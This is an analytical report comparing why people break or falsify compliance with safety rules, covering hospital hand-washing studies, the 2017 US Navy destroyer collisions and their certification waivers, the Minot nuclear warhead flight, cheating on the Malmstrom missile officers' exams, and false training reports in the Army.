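Results varied widely between wards, from a fall of two points to a rise of 70. Huis and colleagues looked for reasons in attendance records, managers' logbooks and a survey of nurses.

How fully a ward carried out its programme did not explain the variation. Five wards held two team meetings instead of three and did no worse. Nurses on leadership wards were more likely to complete the knowledge quiz (37 per cent against 13 per cent), but within each programme, completing it did not predict a greater improvement, as would be expected if most nurses already knew the rule.

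Wards that started with high compliance improved less. This explained why children's wards seemed to respond poorly, since their nurses had washed their hands more often from the start. Some of the pattern may be a statistical artefact, because a ward that has a bad week by chance during the first measurement will tend to look better at the next one whatever its manager does.

The survey answers suggest that leadership and colleagues matter. Six months after the programmes ended, compliance had risen more on wards where nurses said that their manager held them accountable and that team members corrected one another. The same was true among wards that had received only the standard programme, where some managers had presumably done these things without prompting. But the correlations were moderate, and only 48 per cent of nurses returned the survey. Nurses on a ward that is doing well may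 also give their manager too much credit. Within the leadership group, the answers were not significantly related to the gains. Huis and colleagues suggest that the programme had made these wards too alike to show a relationship. That analysis included only 17 wards, so a real relationship could also easily have gone undetected.

Compliance began to fall in one of the three hospitals after the programmes ended, but held steady or rose further in the other two. Those two had made hand washing a hospital-wide priority, while the third had been less explicit about it. Senior managers' support may therefore help ward managers sustain an improvement. Huis and colleagues raise this only as a question, since the three hospitals could differ in many other ways.

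The trial is the strongest evidence so far that leadership can change compliance, because it changed how managers behaved rather than relying on finding good managers already in place. It does not separate the influence of managers from the influence of colleagues, since every leadership ward worked on both.

### Fatigue over a shift

A good manager may have limited influence over a nurse in the eleventh hour of a shift. *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) studied 4,157 caregivers in 35 American hospitals. It used data from Proventix, whose badges and dispensers record by radio whether staff clean their hands. According to the Pharmaceutical Journal, the system counted a wash as due on entering and on leaving a patient's room whenever the visit lasted 20 seconds or more. It recorded 13.7 million occasions when a wash was due.

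Hand-washing compliance averaged about 43 per cent in the first hour of a 12-hour shift and 35 per cent in the last, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015). Using a statistical model, Dai and colleagues estimated the fall at 8.7 percentage points. The fall was steeper when the work was more intense.

The researchers think tired people neglect secondary tasks first. In Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death*, Milkman says neither the time of day nor individual differences explain the effect. A rush of work before handover could still produce some of it. But Dai and colleagues also found that staff complied more after longer breaks between shifts, particularly if they had worked long hours in the previous week. A rush before handover would not easily explain that, so fatigue is the more convincing explanation.

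Steiny Wellsjo later found a similar but smaller effect in another company's records, which covered 13,606 workers and 123 million occasions for hand washing. Compliance fell by 5.9 percentage points over a 12-hour shift and was 1.4 points lower on night shifts than on day shifts.

Suppose ten hospital staff work a 12-hour shift and each has 68 occasions to wash their hands, or 680 in total. Their compliance starts at 43 per cent and falls steadily by 8.7 percentage points over the shift. Because the fall is steady, their average compliance is 4.35 points below the starting rate, which is half the full drop.

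680 × 0.0435 ≈ 30 additional missed washes per shift

With two such shifts a day, staff on the ward miss nearly 1,800 more washes a month than if everyone kept to their starting rate. Steiny Wellsjo's smaller estimate would give about 20 extra missed washes per shift instead of 30. Even staff who never tired and washed 43 per cent of the time would miss about 388 of the 680. Fatigue accounts for only about 7 per cent of all missed washes in this example, so shorter shifts would help but would not prevent most of them.

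Some estimates of the harm are probably too high. Knowledge at Wharton reports the researchers' calculation that raising compliance by 8.7 percentage points could prevent up to 1.2 million infections and 70,000 deaths a year in the United States. The calculation relies on a Swiss finding that each additional point of compliance was associated with 3.9 fewer infections per 1,000 patients. At that rate, an 8.7-point rise would prevent 34 infections per 1,000 patients, when only about 50 per 1,000 become infected. So small a change in behaviour seems unlikely to eliminate two-thirds of hospital infections. Steiny Wellsjo assumes 2 per cent fewer infections for each point, which would imply a reduction of about 17 per cent.

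### Habit and unfamiliar wards

Steiny Wellsjo argues that many workers wash their hands out of habit rather than deciding to each time. Over a shift, compliance fell 43 per cent less among the workers with the highest compliance than among those with the lowest, as one would expect if habits take little effort. They had no such advantage when something disrupted their routine. Across all workers, compliance was 3.0 points lower on a shift in an unfamiliar department and 1.4 points lower when they returned from a long break, such as a few weeks away. Rest between shifts seems to help, but a long absence can weaken the habit.

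These findings suggest that a nurse who fills a staffing gap in another department may be somewhat less likely to follow the hand-washing rule there, even with the same training and attitude to infection. An observer could easily mistake this effect for carelessness or a poor safety culture on the ward.

Individual differences can also be larger than differences between units. Kim and Lee (2021), in *Factors Influencing Emergency Department Nurses' Compliance with Standard Precautions Using Multilevel Analysis*, surveyed 140 nurses in nine South Korean emergency departments about a wider set of infection precautions. Differences between departments accounted for only 18.9 per cent of the variation in compliance, and differences between nurses in the same department accounted for the rest. However, the nurses rated their own behaviour, with an average score of 4.29 out of 5. Only nine of the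 32 hospitals the researchers approached took part, so the survey may have missed the departments with the worst practice.

### Electronic monitoring and its withdrawal

When staff know a rule but often break it, an obvious response is to monitor them. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied what happened when 71 hospital units introduced badges that tracked each person's hand washing. The study covers three and a half years.

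Because the units activated the system at different times, Staats, Dai and colleagues could separate the effect of monitoring from a general trend like the one that complicated the English central-line programme (2015 conference summary of the same title). They found a large increase in compliance. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that daily use of soap and sanitiser dispensers rose from 28.4 to 46 times per bed when monitoring began. Workers without badges did not change their behaviour, which is further evidence that the badges caused the rise.

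Dispenser use kept rising until the twentieth month and then declined. After three years it had returned to the level of the first month, still well above the level before monitoring. The researchers calculated that losing the whole gain would take ten years of decline, but that projection extends far beyond their data.

Monitoring helped more in units where more staff already followed the rule, but in the Dutch trial, wards with higher compliance at the start improved less. This may be because the Dutch leadership programme was meant to create norms where they were weak, while a badge only provides information. Staff who already care about hand washing may be readier to act on that information. The two studies also measured compliance differently, so their results may conflict less than they appear to.

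Nine units later stopped monitoring individuals, though their dispensers still recorded use. Compliance fell below its level before monitoring began. The researchers suggest that monitoring had "crowded out" internal motivation, so that staff washed because someone was checking and lost that reason too when the checks stopped. Dai acknowledges in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that they had no data on the underlying psychology. The nine units were not chosen at random, and a unit that abandons monitoring may also have a new manager, a smaller budget or less interest in hand washing. Staff could also have taken the withdrawal as a sign that their superiors no longer cared. The result is a reason to doubt that temporary monitoring will create a lasting habit, but it is weaker evidence that monitoring damages motivation.

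### What observation does to the figures

Staff in the fatigue study knew that the badges were recording them, so the 43 per cent compliance at the start of a shift was measured under observation. They would probably have washed less without badges, given how much dispenser use rose when monitoring began. It is unknown whether their compliance would also have fallen faster during the shift.

That figure is not comparable with the roughly 20 per cent that the Dutch observers recorded before their trial, so the difference cannot be attributed to surveillance. The Dutch observers watched nurses caring for patients and checked whether they washed on the occasions listed by the World Health Organization. The badge system recorded only what people did at the door, so it could not detect whether a nurse touched a contaminated dressing and then the patient without washing in between.

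Hospitals can avoid some of these problems by measuring how much soap and sanitiser a ward uses. According to ISID's *Guide to Infection Control in the Healthcare Setting*, this covers day and night shifts, takes less labour than direct observation and minimises bias. But a ward's total does not show who washed their hands or whether they did so at the right moment, and a manager needs to know both to correct a particular person or habit.

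### Champions as coaches and auditors

Many hospitals appoint "champions", staff who encourage their colleagues to wash their hands. Goedken, Livorsi and colleagues (2019), in *The role as a champion is to not only monitor*, interviewed 173 staff at ten American veterans' hospitals between 2014 and 2017. All ten hospitals used the term, but they disagreed about what a champion should do.

Most people described the champion as a coach who taught and reminded colleagues, but a majority also expected the champion to record who complied. Some champions did this openly and others in secret, and one employee said the hospital used to call them "secret shoppers". An infection-control specialist at the same hospital wanted observers to speak up when they saw a lapse without revealing their role. This is difficult because a correction may prompt the colleague to wash, in which case the record no longer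 shows normal behaviour. Saying nothing keeps the record more accurate but may put a patient at risk.

Champions also struggled with rank, competing duties and staff turnover. Nurse managers often chose the champions, and some volunteered, but in either case a junior nurse still lacked the standing to challenge a senior doctor.

Goedken and colleagues recommend that hospitals have different people do the coaching and the auditing. They base this on what staff told them, and did not compare compliance under champions who did both jobs with compliance under champions who only coached. They cite earlier projects in which champions appeared to work well. At one hospital in the American Midwest, a different champion each day gave doctors immediate feedback, and compliance rose and stayed higher. At a hospital in Cape Town, an independent infection-control team carried out the audits and champions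 used the results to teach their colleagues. Compliance improved there too, although the champions were only one part of the programme.

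## US Navy ships in Japan before the 2017 collisions

In the summer of 2017, two US Navy destroyers based in Yokosuka, Japan, collided with merchant ships within ten weeks of each other, and 17 sailors died. A warship's captain has far more formal authority than a ward manager or a hospital consultant, but does not choose how often the ship sails or how much time the crew has to train. Ships based in the United States had the same Navy standards but a different schedule, so comparing the two groups helps to separate what captains did from what their headquarters required of them.

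### The collisions

USS Fitzgerald was crossing a crowded sea lane at night on 17 June when the container ship ACX Crystal struck its side. Professional Mariner reported that seven sailors died. According to the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), the bridge team failed to distinguish two vessels that were close together, and did not use every available means to work out how near they would pass. Sailors in the combat information centre, who track other ships by radar, did not know the Crystal was there. When the officer in charge of the watch finally ordered more speed and a hard left turn, the officer relaying the orders froze, and another sailor put the rudder over about 30 seconds before impact. Nobody on either ship tried to radio the other. According to the Navy summary in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017),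 the destroyer's three most senior leaders were absent.

USS John S. McCain was approaching Singapore before dawn on 21 August. Its second-in-command and its navigator had recommended putting a larger team on duty at 5 am for the confined waters ahead. The captain delayed this until 6 am, partly to let the crew rest, and stayed on the bridge himself from 1.15 am. When the helmsman had trouble with both steering and speed, the captain ordered the crew to split the tasks between two consoles. The crew moved the steering to the second console by mistake, and the helmsman announced that he had lost control of the steering.

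In the confusion, control of the steering passed between stations four times in two minutes. The crew also slowed only one of the two propeller shafts, which tightened the ship's turn to the left. At 5.24 am the ship crossed in front of the tanker Alnic MC, which struck it. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48, according to *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators concluded that the crew could have steered the ship throughout.

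### Two home ports, two schedules

Navy crews must earn and regularly renew certifications in areas such as seamanship, navigation and air warfare. Pendleton (2017), in *Navy Readiness*, gave the Senate figures on this from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The table shows how the Navy planned to divide its cruisers' and destroyers' time, in per cent. "Sustainment" is time when a ship stays ready to deploy again.

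| Home port | Maintenance | Training | Deployment | Sustainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 26 | 19 | 36 |
| Japan | 33 | 0 | 67 | 0 |

Crews in Japan trained while under way or between voyages, which Navy personnel called "train on the margins". Officials told GAO that US-based crews completed all their certifications before deploying, with few exceptions. Among crews in Japan, the share of expired certifications rose from 7 per cent in January 2015 to 37 per cent in June 2017, and more than two-thirds of these had been out of date for at least five months. Eight of the 11 cruisers and destroyers in Japan had expired certifications for seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare, according to a GAO analysis described in KJRH's *Concerns raised over safety of US Navy's Pacific fleet*. Certifications usually expired because of the ships' operating schedule.

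The U.S. Navy reviewers found that cruisers and destroyers in the region spent an average of 162 days under way in 2016, up from 116 in 2015. Commanders cancelled 84 training events for Japan-based ships because of operational demands. In the 2016 financial year they also rescheduled, shortened or cancelled ten of 18 planned maintenance periods.

The difference in training time is well documented, but its effect on behaviour is less certain. The comparison relies on officials' statements for ships based in the US, and a certification is a rough guide to what a crew does at sea. USS Antietam, another Yokosuka ship, held a current seamanship certification when it ran aground in January 2017. Assessors who tested Fitzgerald's navigation that February noted poor communication in most of the exercises but left it out of their summary. The navigation test did not cover avoiding other ships. Being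 based in the US did not guarantee safety either. USS Lake Champlain, the only one of that year's four accident ships not based in Japan, collided with a South Korean fishing boat in May.

### How the waiver became routine

A ship without a current certification could still sail if its captain filed a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan. The reviewers describe how this waiver was supposed to work:

1. A certification expires. Either the ship has been too busy for the crew to renew it, or a shortage of sailors, training or maintenance prevents them from passing.
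2. The captain writes a plan that sets out the risks of operating without it, ways to reduce them and a route back to certification. Extra supervision or borrowed sailors might reduce the risk in the meantime.
3. Headquarters staff judge whether these measures are adequate.
4. Senior commanders take the remaining risk into account when they decide which missions to give the ship.

The Navy intended expired certifications to be rare, but by 2017 nearly every ship in Japan had at least one, along with a plan to cover the lapse. The plans almost always listed a lack of training time as the cause and rescheduled training as the remedy, which did not make the ship safer in the meantime. Headquarters staff accepted the plans anyway, and a ship with its paperwork in order appeared to be available for work.

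In Japan, the same commander was responsible for preparing ships and for sending them on missions, and no independent body checked the certification process. If he refused to waive a missing certification, he would lose a ship he needed. The ships kept completing their missions, which made past waivers look sound, much as safe landings had reassured NASA managers during the normalisation of deviance before the Challenger accident. Captains were open about the missing certifications, and their superiors knew about them and had a procedure for waiving them. US missile crews and Army units, by contrast, reported compliance they had not achieved.

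### Captains and headquarters

The U.S. Navy reviewers blamed leadership on both destroyers. On McCain, they criticised the captain's choice of people for the watch and his order to rearrange the controls while the ship was in a busy shipping lane. They also found that crews, particularly in Japan, believed their captain could not refuse a mission, no matter the consequences for the ship. This fits what the reviewers call a "can-do" culture, which they valued in combat but thought had weakened basic safety standards.

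Captains could have corrected some failures through closer supervision, without more money or a lighter schedule. On the USS Lake Champlain, some sailors believed that the watch had kept a required log of nearby ships, but nobody had kept it for several days.

The headquarters of the Seventh Fleet, which directs US naval operations in the western Pacific, treated every task as a priority and generally did not ask for additional ships. It had held no scheduling conferences since November 2016. These were also leaders' decisions, but the leaders who made them rarely if ever saw how a particular bridge team worked.

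### Training and the submarine comparison

Three of the sailors on McCain's bridge that morning were on loan from Antietam, which was under repair. McCain's records listed two of them as qualified from the day they came aboard, although neither had done anything to requalify on the new ship. Bridge equipment varied so much across the fleet that sailors could not expect a familiar layout even on a ship of the same class.

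The Navy managed equipment changes better on submarines. Before one submarine received new systems, its crew got a list of the qualifications the installation would invalidate and a phased plan for regaining them. McCain's crew received long but ambiguous guidance three months before work began on their new bridge system. The accompanying training assessment left out the enlisted sailors who would steer the ship.

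Navigation inspectors found an average of six faults on submarines and 35 on cruisers, destroyers and minesweepers, although all had the same basic navigation equipment. Experts told the reviewers that submarine technicians both operate and maintain their equipment, and tend to be more proficient and hold higher standards. Submarine crews also differ from surface crews in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. It does show that the submarine force already had a workable method for a problem that the surface fleet left to each ship.

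### Crew sizes and working hours

In the early 2000s the Navy cut its crews to save money, without analysis to support the cuts. Pendleton reported that by 2015 annual personnel costs had fallen by $0.6 million per destroyer, while maintenance costs had risen by $9.3 million. The Navy later reversed some of the cuts. A 2014 Navy study found that sailors were on duty for 108 hours a week, compared with the 81 allowed, and slept less than planned.

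These problems affected the whole fleet, so they do not explain why certifications lapsed in Japan in particular. The Navy originally set higher staffing targets for ships in Japan than for ships deploying from the United States. Between 2014 and 2016 it gave both groups the same target, which was to fill 92 per cent of positions with sailors of the right skills and rank. Even with similar staffing, crews in Japan could be more tired because they spent more time at sea. Survey responses from 21 of the 22 ships based there mentioned exhaustion, stress or lack of sleep, though the reviewers gave no comparable figure for US-based ships.

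Fatigue affected the Fitzgerald team directly. The crew's shore leave ended at 6 am and a full day of demanding work followed, so the people on watch from 10 pm to 2 am had not rested properly. On McCain, the larger navigation team was not yet on duty when the ship collided, partly because the captain wanted to let people sleep. It is hard to attribute that decision to poor leadership or overwork alone.

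### The touch-screen controls

McCain's crew steered and set the ship's speed with a new touch-screen system. NTSB investigators concluded that its design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision", as quoted in Professional Mariner. The crew was using a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against transferring the steering by accident, according to NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*.

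The U.S. Navy reviewers found similar problems on other ships. Most of the sailors they interviewed considered the touch-screen throttle unusable and used a trackball and buttons instead. Of the first 12 ships to receive an earlier version of the system, eight reported intermittently losing throttle control, and the Navy took nine months to fix the fault. McCain also had no posted procedure on the bridge for transferring steering and throttle control on the morning of its collision.

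The touch-screen convincingly explains part of the McCain collision, but it does not explain the Fitzgerald collision. Fitzgerald's crew could not bring other ships' identification signals onto their main radar display, but they could see the same information on a separate screen. In August 2019, Navy officials announced that they would start replacing the touch-screens on destroyers with mechanical controls in summer 2020.

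### Commanders' failures and missing resources

Admiral Bill Moran, the Navy's second most senior officer, told a congressional committee in September 2017 that the accidents were "not about resourcing" but about safety and leadership at sea, according to WGNO's *Congress grills Navy on ship collisions*. GAO's auditors emphasised lost training time, small crews and late maintenance in their testimony to the same committee.

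Moran's view has a good deal of merit. A tired and poorly trained crew can still sound an alarm, use the radio or call the captain. The reviewers found that Navy ships had enough sensor data to navigate safely, and most ships in Japan worked to the same punishing schedule that year without an accident. WTKR's *US Navy ships in deadly collisions had dismal training records* (2017) also reported that the two destroyers had worse training records than the average Pacific warship. Their captains could be the cause, but an especially heavy schedule would also lead to a poor record.

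*Collision Reports Reveal Bigger Issue*, published by the U.S. Naval Institute, argues that punishing commanders will probably not address the underlying problem unless the collisions were two unconnected cases of poor leadership. That seems unlikely, because both ships belonged to a small force and were missing the same training time. McCain's captain pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018 and the Navy dismissed the Seventh Fleet's commander, but neither step gave the next crew time to train.

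The auditors could not show that more training time would have prevented either collision, which weakens their case. The U.S. Navy reviewers concluded that, apart from manpower, direct funding for the readiness of Japan-based ships was not a contributing factor. The scarcest resource was time, and senior commanders had some control over it because they could have turned down tasks or asked for other ships.

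The two sides came closer to agreement after the Navy finished its inquiries. Professional Mariner's *Navy review finds weakness in surface fleet manning, training* reports that Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy, said demand for certified ships had exceeded supply. WorkBoat's *NTSB releases report on Navy destroyer John S McCain* reports that the NTSB later attributed the McCain collision to the Navy's lack of operational oversight. Decisions at headquarters are the best-supported explanation for the difference between home ports, but the conduct of captains and their watch teams better explains why these two ships had collisions when others on the same schedule did not.

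### After the reforms

The Navy cancelled all the waivers in October 2017. Any operation outside the surface force's guidance now requires notice to a four-star fleet commander, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later 2019* (2019). An officer who has to tell an admiral about each exception is less likely to treat it as a formality, although notice is weaker than permission. In April 2018 the Navy announced a separate command to oversee the readiness of ships in Japan (U.S. Navy, *Special Report Surface Force Readiness Reforms*). This addressed the conflict of interest behind the waivers.

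The 2017 reviewers had doubted that such changes would last. They wrote that after earlier accidents, leaders had paused operations, assembled a team and listed actions to take, but the Navy then forgot the lessons. A fire in July 2020 that destroyed USS Bonhomme Richard, an amphibious assault ship under repair in San Diego, gave some support to this worry. The Navy's inquiry found that the crew was badly prepared to fight the fire, and that the Navy had not rigorously applied the rules it introduced after a shipyard fire wrecked the submarine USS Miami in 2012. The fire is little evidence of whether the collision reforms worked, because the ship was in an American port and the hazard was different, but it does suggest that poor follow-through was not limited to ships in Japan.

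A year later, USNI News' *Lawmakers Survey* (2021) reported that 94 per cent of sailors in a survey for members of Congress linked the Navy's "damaging operational failures" to its culture and leadership. Opinions gathered after several well-publicised accidents are weak evidence of their causes. The same report also criticised training resources and ship maintenance.

Fatigue and crew shortages have proved harder to fix than the waivers. The Navy issued a fatigue policy in 2017, but GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) found that ships applied it inconsistently and that only 14 per cent of officers were getting adequate sleep. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the Navy had also been measuring crews against the number of positions it could afford instead of the number its studies called for. In a follow-up, GAO found that the Navy had carried out four of its eight recommendations, including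 systematic collection of fatigue data, but many ships were still short of sailors.

The Navy's staffing figures can be misleading because it counts some junior sailors as filling senior positions, according to gCaptain's *GAO Urges U.S. Navy to Improve Ship Crewing Data Management*. In an audit published in September 2024, GAO found that 63 per cent of the executive officers who answered its survey had moderate to extreme difficulty completing repairs at sea with the crew they had. Some sailors also lacked adequate training for their positions. Defense News' *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea* reports that the Navy was short of nearly 14,000 enlisted sailors in late 2023.

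Demand for ships has not eased either. Military Times' *The US Navy has battled operational tempo ordeals for years* (August 2026) described repeatedly extended deployments and missed maintenance during operations against Iran. The aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford had returned in May after 326 days at sea, the longest carrier deployment since the Vietnam War. Families of sailors on another carrier, USS Abraham Lincoln, said some of the crew were struggling with their mental health after 250 days without a port visit, though Navy leaders disputed accounts of worsening conditions aboard.

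## US missile crews and Army units that reported compliance they had not achieved

Unlike the Navy captains who filed waivers, many Air Force missile officers and Army officers believed it was too risky to admit a shortfall, so they reported full compliance. In a different failure a few years before the missile officers' cheating came to light, crews in the Air Force's nuclear forces skipped checks mainly to save time.

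### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana without the crew's knowledge. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. The bomber carried twelve missiles, six under each wing. Maintenance staff had removed the warheads from the missiles under one wing but not the other.

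Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* (2007) traced the mix-up to scheduling. A supervisor had swapped one pylon for another whose parts would expire sooner, and staff prepared the replacement. The squadron had a signed weekly schedule, but everyone worked from informal slides that a very junior airman put together. Those slides still listed the original pylon. Officers approved each week's schedule by signing a cover sheet, without reviewing the whole document.

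A cruise missile looks the same from the outside whether or not it holds a warhead, so several people had to verify the payload before the bomber left. The table lists the checks described in Raaberg's account and in the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel.

| Person or team | Required check | What people did instead |
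|---|---|---|
| Crew opening the storage shelter | Read the payload label on every missile before any other work begins | Crews had got used to hooking up the trailer while the check was still going on |
| Tow driver | Verify the payload before connecting the trailer | Drivers skipped this if someone told them the shelter crew had done it |
| Munitions control room | Look up the pylon's status before allowing the move | Controllers routinely gave permission without looking |
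| Aircraft crew chief | Verify the payloads before accepting the load | The crew chief accepted the load without the check |
| Bomber's radar navigator | Check all twelve missiles | Some in the squadron described a habit of "spot checks"; this navigator looked at one missile, on the harmless pylon |

The two accounts differ on the fourth check. Raaberg does not mention a check by the crew chief, and notes that the manuals never required the team loading the aircraft to look at the payload.

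The Defense Science Board said the shelter check should take about 45 minutes, but the crew had the armed pylon out of its shelter in about 22. One tow driver did not see anyone carrying the flashlight needed to read the labels. Staff had once marked harmless pylons with placards on several sides and orange cones around them, but by 2007 they used ordinary sheets of paper. Nobody noticed that the prepared pylon had two of these signs and the armed one had none.

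One supervisor nearly stopped the move when she told a sergeant by phone that the armed pylon had never been through her workshop. The sergeant did not find the pylon on the schedule he checked, so he called the team at the shelter, who told him he had the wrong schedule. He found the pylon on another one and never called the supervisor back.

The bomber landed at 11.23 am, and the Los Angeles Times' *How warheads made an unplanned flight* reports that about nine hours passed before a Barksdale ground crew came to unload its missiles. The crew followed the procedure and found the warheads.

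Earlier inspections had given little warning. Minot's bomb wing had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996, although it failed another in 2003. In June 2007, a two-person crew failed an unannounced evaluation on the same missile check, and the sergeant from that crew was on the team that moved the armed pylon two months later. Raaberg called this the only "sliver" of a trend. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reports that Larry Welch, the retired general who led the Defense Science Board study, told the Senate that inspections had become too limited in scope.

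This was mostly practical drift. Crews had found quicker ways to work, and each group relied on the others' checks. There is little sign that anyone falsified a record to satisfy a demanding commander, but officers who signed schedules without fully reading them were already treating a signature as a formality.

The Air Force responded with closer scrutiny. Inspectors who later visited Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had orders to "look deeper, look harder, and look longer", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Three and a half years after the flight, the Defense Science Board recommended fewer inspections of nuclear units, according to Kristensen in *Defense Science Board*. The scrutiny may have contributed to the fear of error that investigators later found among missile crews, but the sequence of events alone is not enough to show this.

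### Exam cheating at Malmstrom

Malmstrom hosts one of the three wings that operate America's land-based nuclear missiles. Its launch officers took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90 per cent. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), officers felt pressure to score 100 per cent every time, and promotions sometimes depended on the scores alone.

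A perfect score is much harder to get than the 90 per cent needed to pass, which allows three wrong answers out of 30. An officer with a 98 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, with each answer independent of the others, would pass more than 99 per cent of the time but get every question right only about 55 per cent of the time.

- Chance of passing a test: about 99.7 per cent
- Chance of full marks on a test: 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55 per cent
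- Chance of full marks on all three tests in a month: 0.98⁹⁰ ≈ 16 per cent

This officer would hardly ever fail, but could expect a perfect score in only about two months a year. An officer who consistently scored 100 per cent would have to be extraordinarily good or be getting help.

Investigators discovered the answer sharing by accident when they found test material on officers' phones while looking into alleged drug use. They traced the sharing back to November 2011, and it had continued for two years. The Air Force implicated 100 officers at a base with roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom*. An inquiry under Lieutenant General Mike Holmes substantiated the allegations against 79 officers and found them unsubstantiated against nine, while other cases remained open. Of the 79, 71 had sent or received answers, three had asked for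 answers without getting any, and five had known about the cheating and not reported it, according to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*.

Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the bomber and missile forces, said that none of these officers had needed the answers to pass. After the cheating came to light, 472 officers from across the missile force retook the exam and 95.6 per cent passed, in line with past results, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. This supports Wilson's claim, because the pass rate should have dropped if many officers had relied on cheating to pass.

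Holmes's team blamed leaders who had tried to eliminate all human error through constant testing, inspection and personal supervision. Officers thought any mistake could end their careers. They had some reason to, because in April 2013 the Air Force took 19 launch officers at Minot off duty after a poor but passing grade. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, the inquiry found that leaders demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for colleagues who might fall short. This harmed safety as well as honesty, because officers afraid of failure hid the weaknesses that training should have corrected.

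The demand for perfection does not fully explain the cheating, because all three missile wings worked under it and the Air Force said it had found cheating only at Malmstrom. Wilson attributed this to four officers at the centre of the ring, three of whom were also under investigation for drugs. He said that if they had served elsewhere, the scandal might have happened there. If he is right, the pressure would explain why so many people accepted the answers, but not why someone started sending them.

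The Air Force investigated the other missile bases less thoroughly than Malmstrom. It asked every crew member about compromised tests and held focus groups, but searched phones only when evidence from Malmstrom pointed to them. Edward Warren, a launch officer at a Wyoming missile base from 2009 to 2013, said he saw a lot of cheating there and blamed the constant demand for perfection, according to WRVO (2014). A few former officers' recollections cannot establish how common cheating was, but they are a reason to doubt that it was confined to one base, because current officers would have risked their careers by admitting to it.

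### What the Air Force changed

The Air Force removed nine leaders at Malmstrom, and the wing commander resigned. None had taken part in the cheating. Wilson said they should have known what their crews were doing. When reporters asked how this fitted with his complaint that leaders had supervised too closely, he replied that a commander can know what is going on without directing everyone's work.

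The monthly tests became pass or fail, with no score kept. Wilson also planned to judge crews over a 17-month cycle, as the Air Force already did with aircrews, using written tests, a simulator and observation on duty. By July 2014, performance in the simulator counted for more in promotions, according to WGBH's *To Stop Cheating Nuclear Officers, Ditch the Grades* (2014).

Dropping the scores removes the reason most of these officers cheated, but simulator sessions could bring the pressure back. Wilson said that crews' monthly sessions were supposed to be training but had turned into evaluations, so officers had lost a place to make mistakes safely.

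Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel treated the problem as wider than one base. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015), he commissioned an internal and an external review of the nuclear forces, and Welch led the external one with a retired admiral.

### Army training that needed more days than the year offered

The standard at Malmstrom was very hard to meet, but Army officers faced requirements that no unit could meet in full. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes how these officers responded. Wong and Gerras, both retired Army officers who taught or did research at the US Army War College, talked with some civilians and "scores" of officers, including captains at two bases, Pentagon staff officers and former battalion and brigade commanders.

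A 2002 War College study found that higher headquarters required 297 days of training a year from company commanders, who are usually captains. The commanders had 256 days available.

297 − 256 = 41 days too many

256 ÷ 297 ≈ 86 per cent

A company that spent every available day on required training could finish about 86 per cent of it. If its commander kept 56 days for training the unit thought it needed, the remaining 200 would cover about 67 per cent. Commanders could narrow the gap by combining or shortening sessions, but a shortened session may not be done properly. The count was 13 years old when Wong and Gerras published, but a 2012 inspection of 16 locations found none where companies could complete all the training and administrative tasks required to prepare for deployment.

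A commander in this position has to skip some tasks. The commander can report that they were skipped, but officers said this was rarely acceptable. One major said the Army would rather have him invent dates for required counselling sessions than admit that he had missed them. So commanders decided which tasks their units would do and which they would only report as done.

Much of the false reporting was petty. One captain described squads of nine in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another said his unit gathered its platoons around the radio, told them "Don't touch girls" and reported its quarterly training on preventing sexual assault as complete. Other false reports concerned whether units were ready to fight. For months, a captain reported 90 per cent of his vehicles as ready, although he believed they would all break down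 if he were ordered to move them.

Officers usually began discussions by denying that they made false reports, but after about 20 minutes they started to mention "fudging" or "checking the box". Wong and Gerras explain the change by ethical fading, in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. An officer may feel uneasy the first time he signs for something that did not happen, but after hundreds of signatures it feels like paperwork. Ticking a box on a form is also easier than lying to a superior's face. The process resembles the normalisation of deviance, except that here people come to accept the false report.

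False reports also help keep the excessive requirements in place. If every unit reports 100 per cent, headquarters has no record showing that units cannot complete all the training, and can add another course. Pentagon staff officers told Wong and Gerras that they did not trust the figures, and some had sent in similar ones themselves. But someone who knows the figures are wrong still cannot tell which training soldiers have missed.

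The study is convincing about how false reporting works, but much less so about how common it is. Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample or count answers, and they could not compare overloaded units with units that had fewer requirements. They concede in *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three* that the behaviour may always have existed in the Army and in most large bureaucracies. If so, cutting requirements back to an earlier level would reduce false reporting but not end it.

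### Strict standards and personal integrity as the remedy

Many leaders see such explanations as excuses. General Mark Welsh, the Air Force's chief of staff, called the Malmstrom cheating a violation of "integrity first", the service's leading core value. Air Force Global Strike Command quoted him as saying that anyone who did not understand the importance of integrity "should find another line of work". Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, argued things could have been very different if one person had spoken up.

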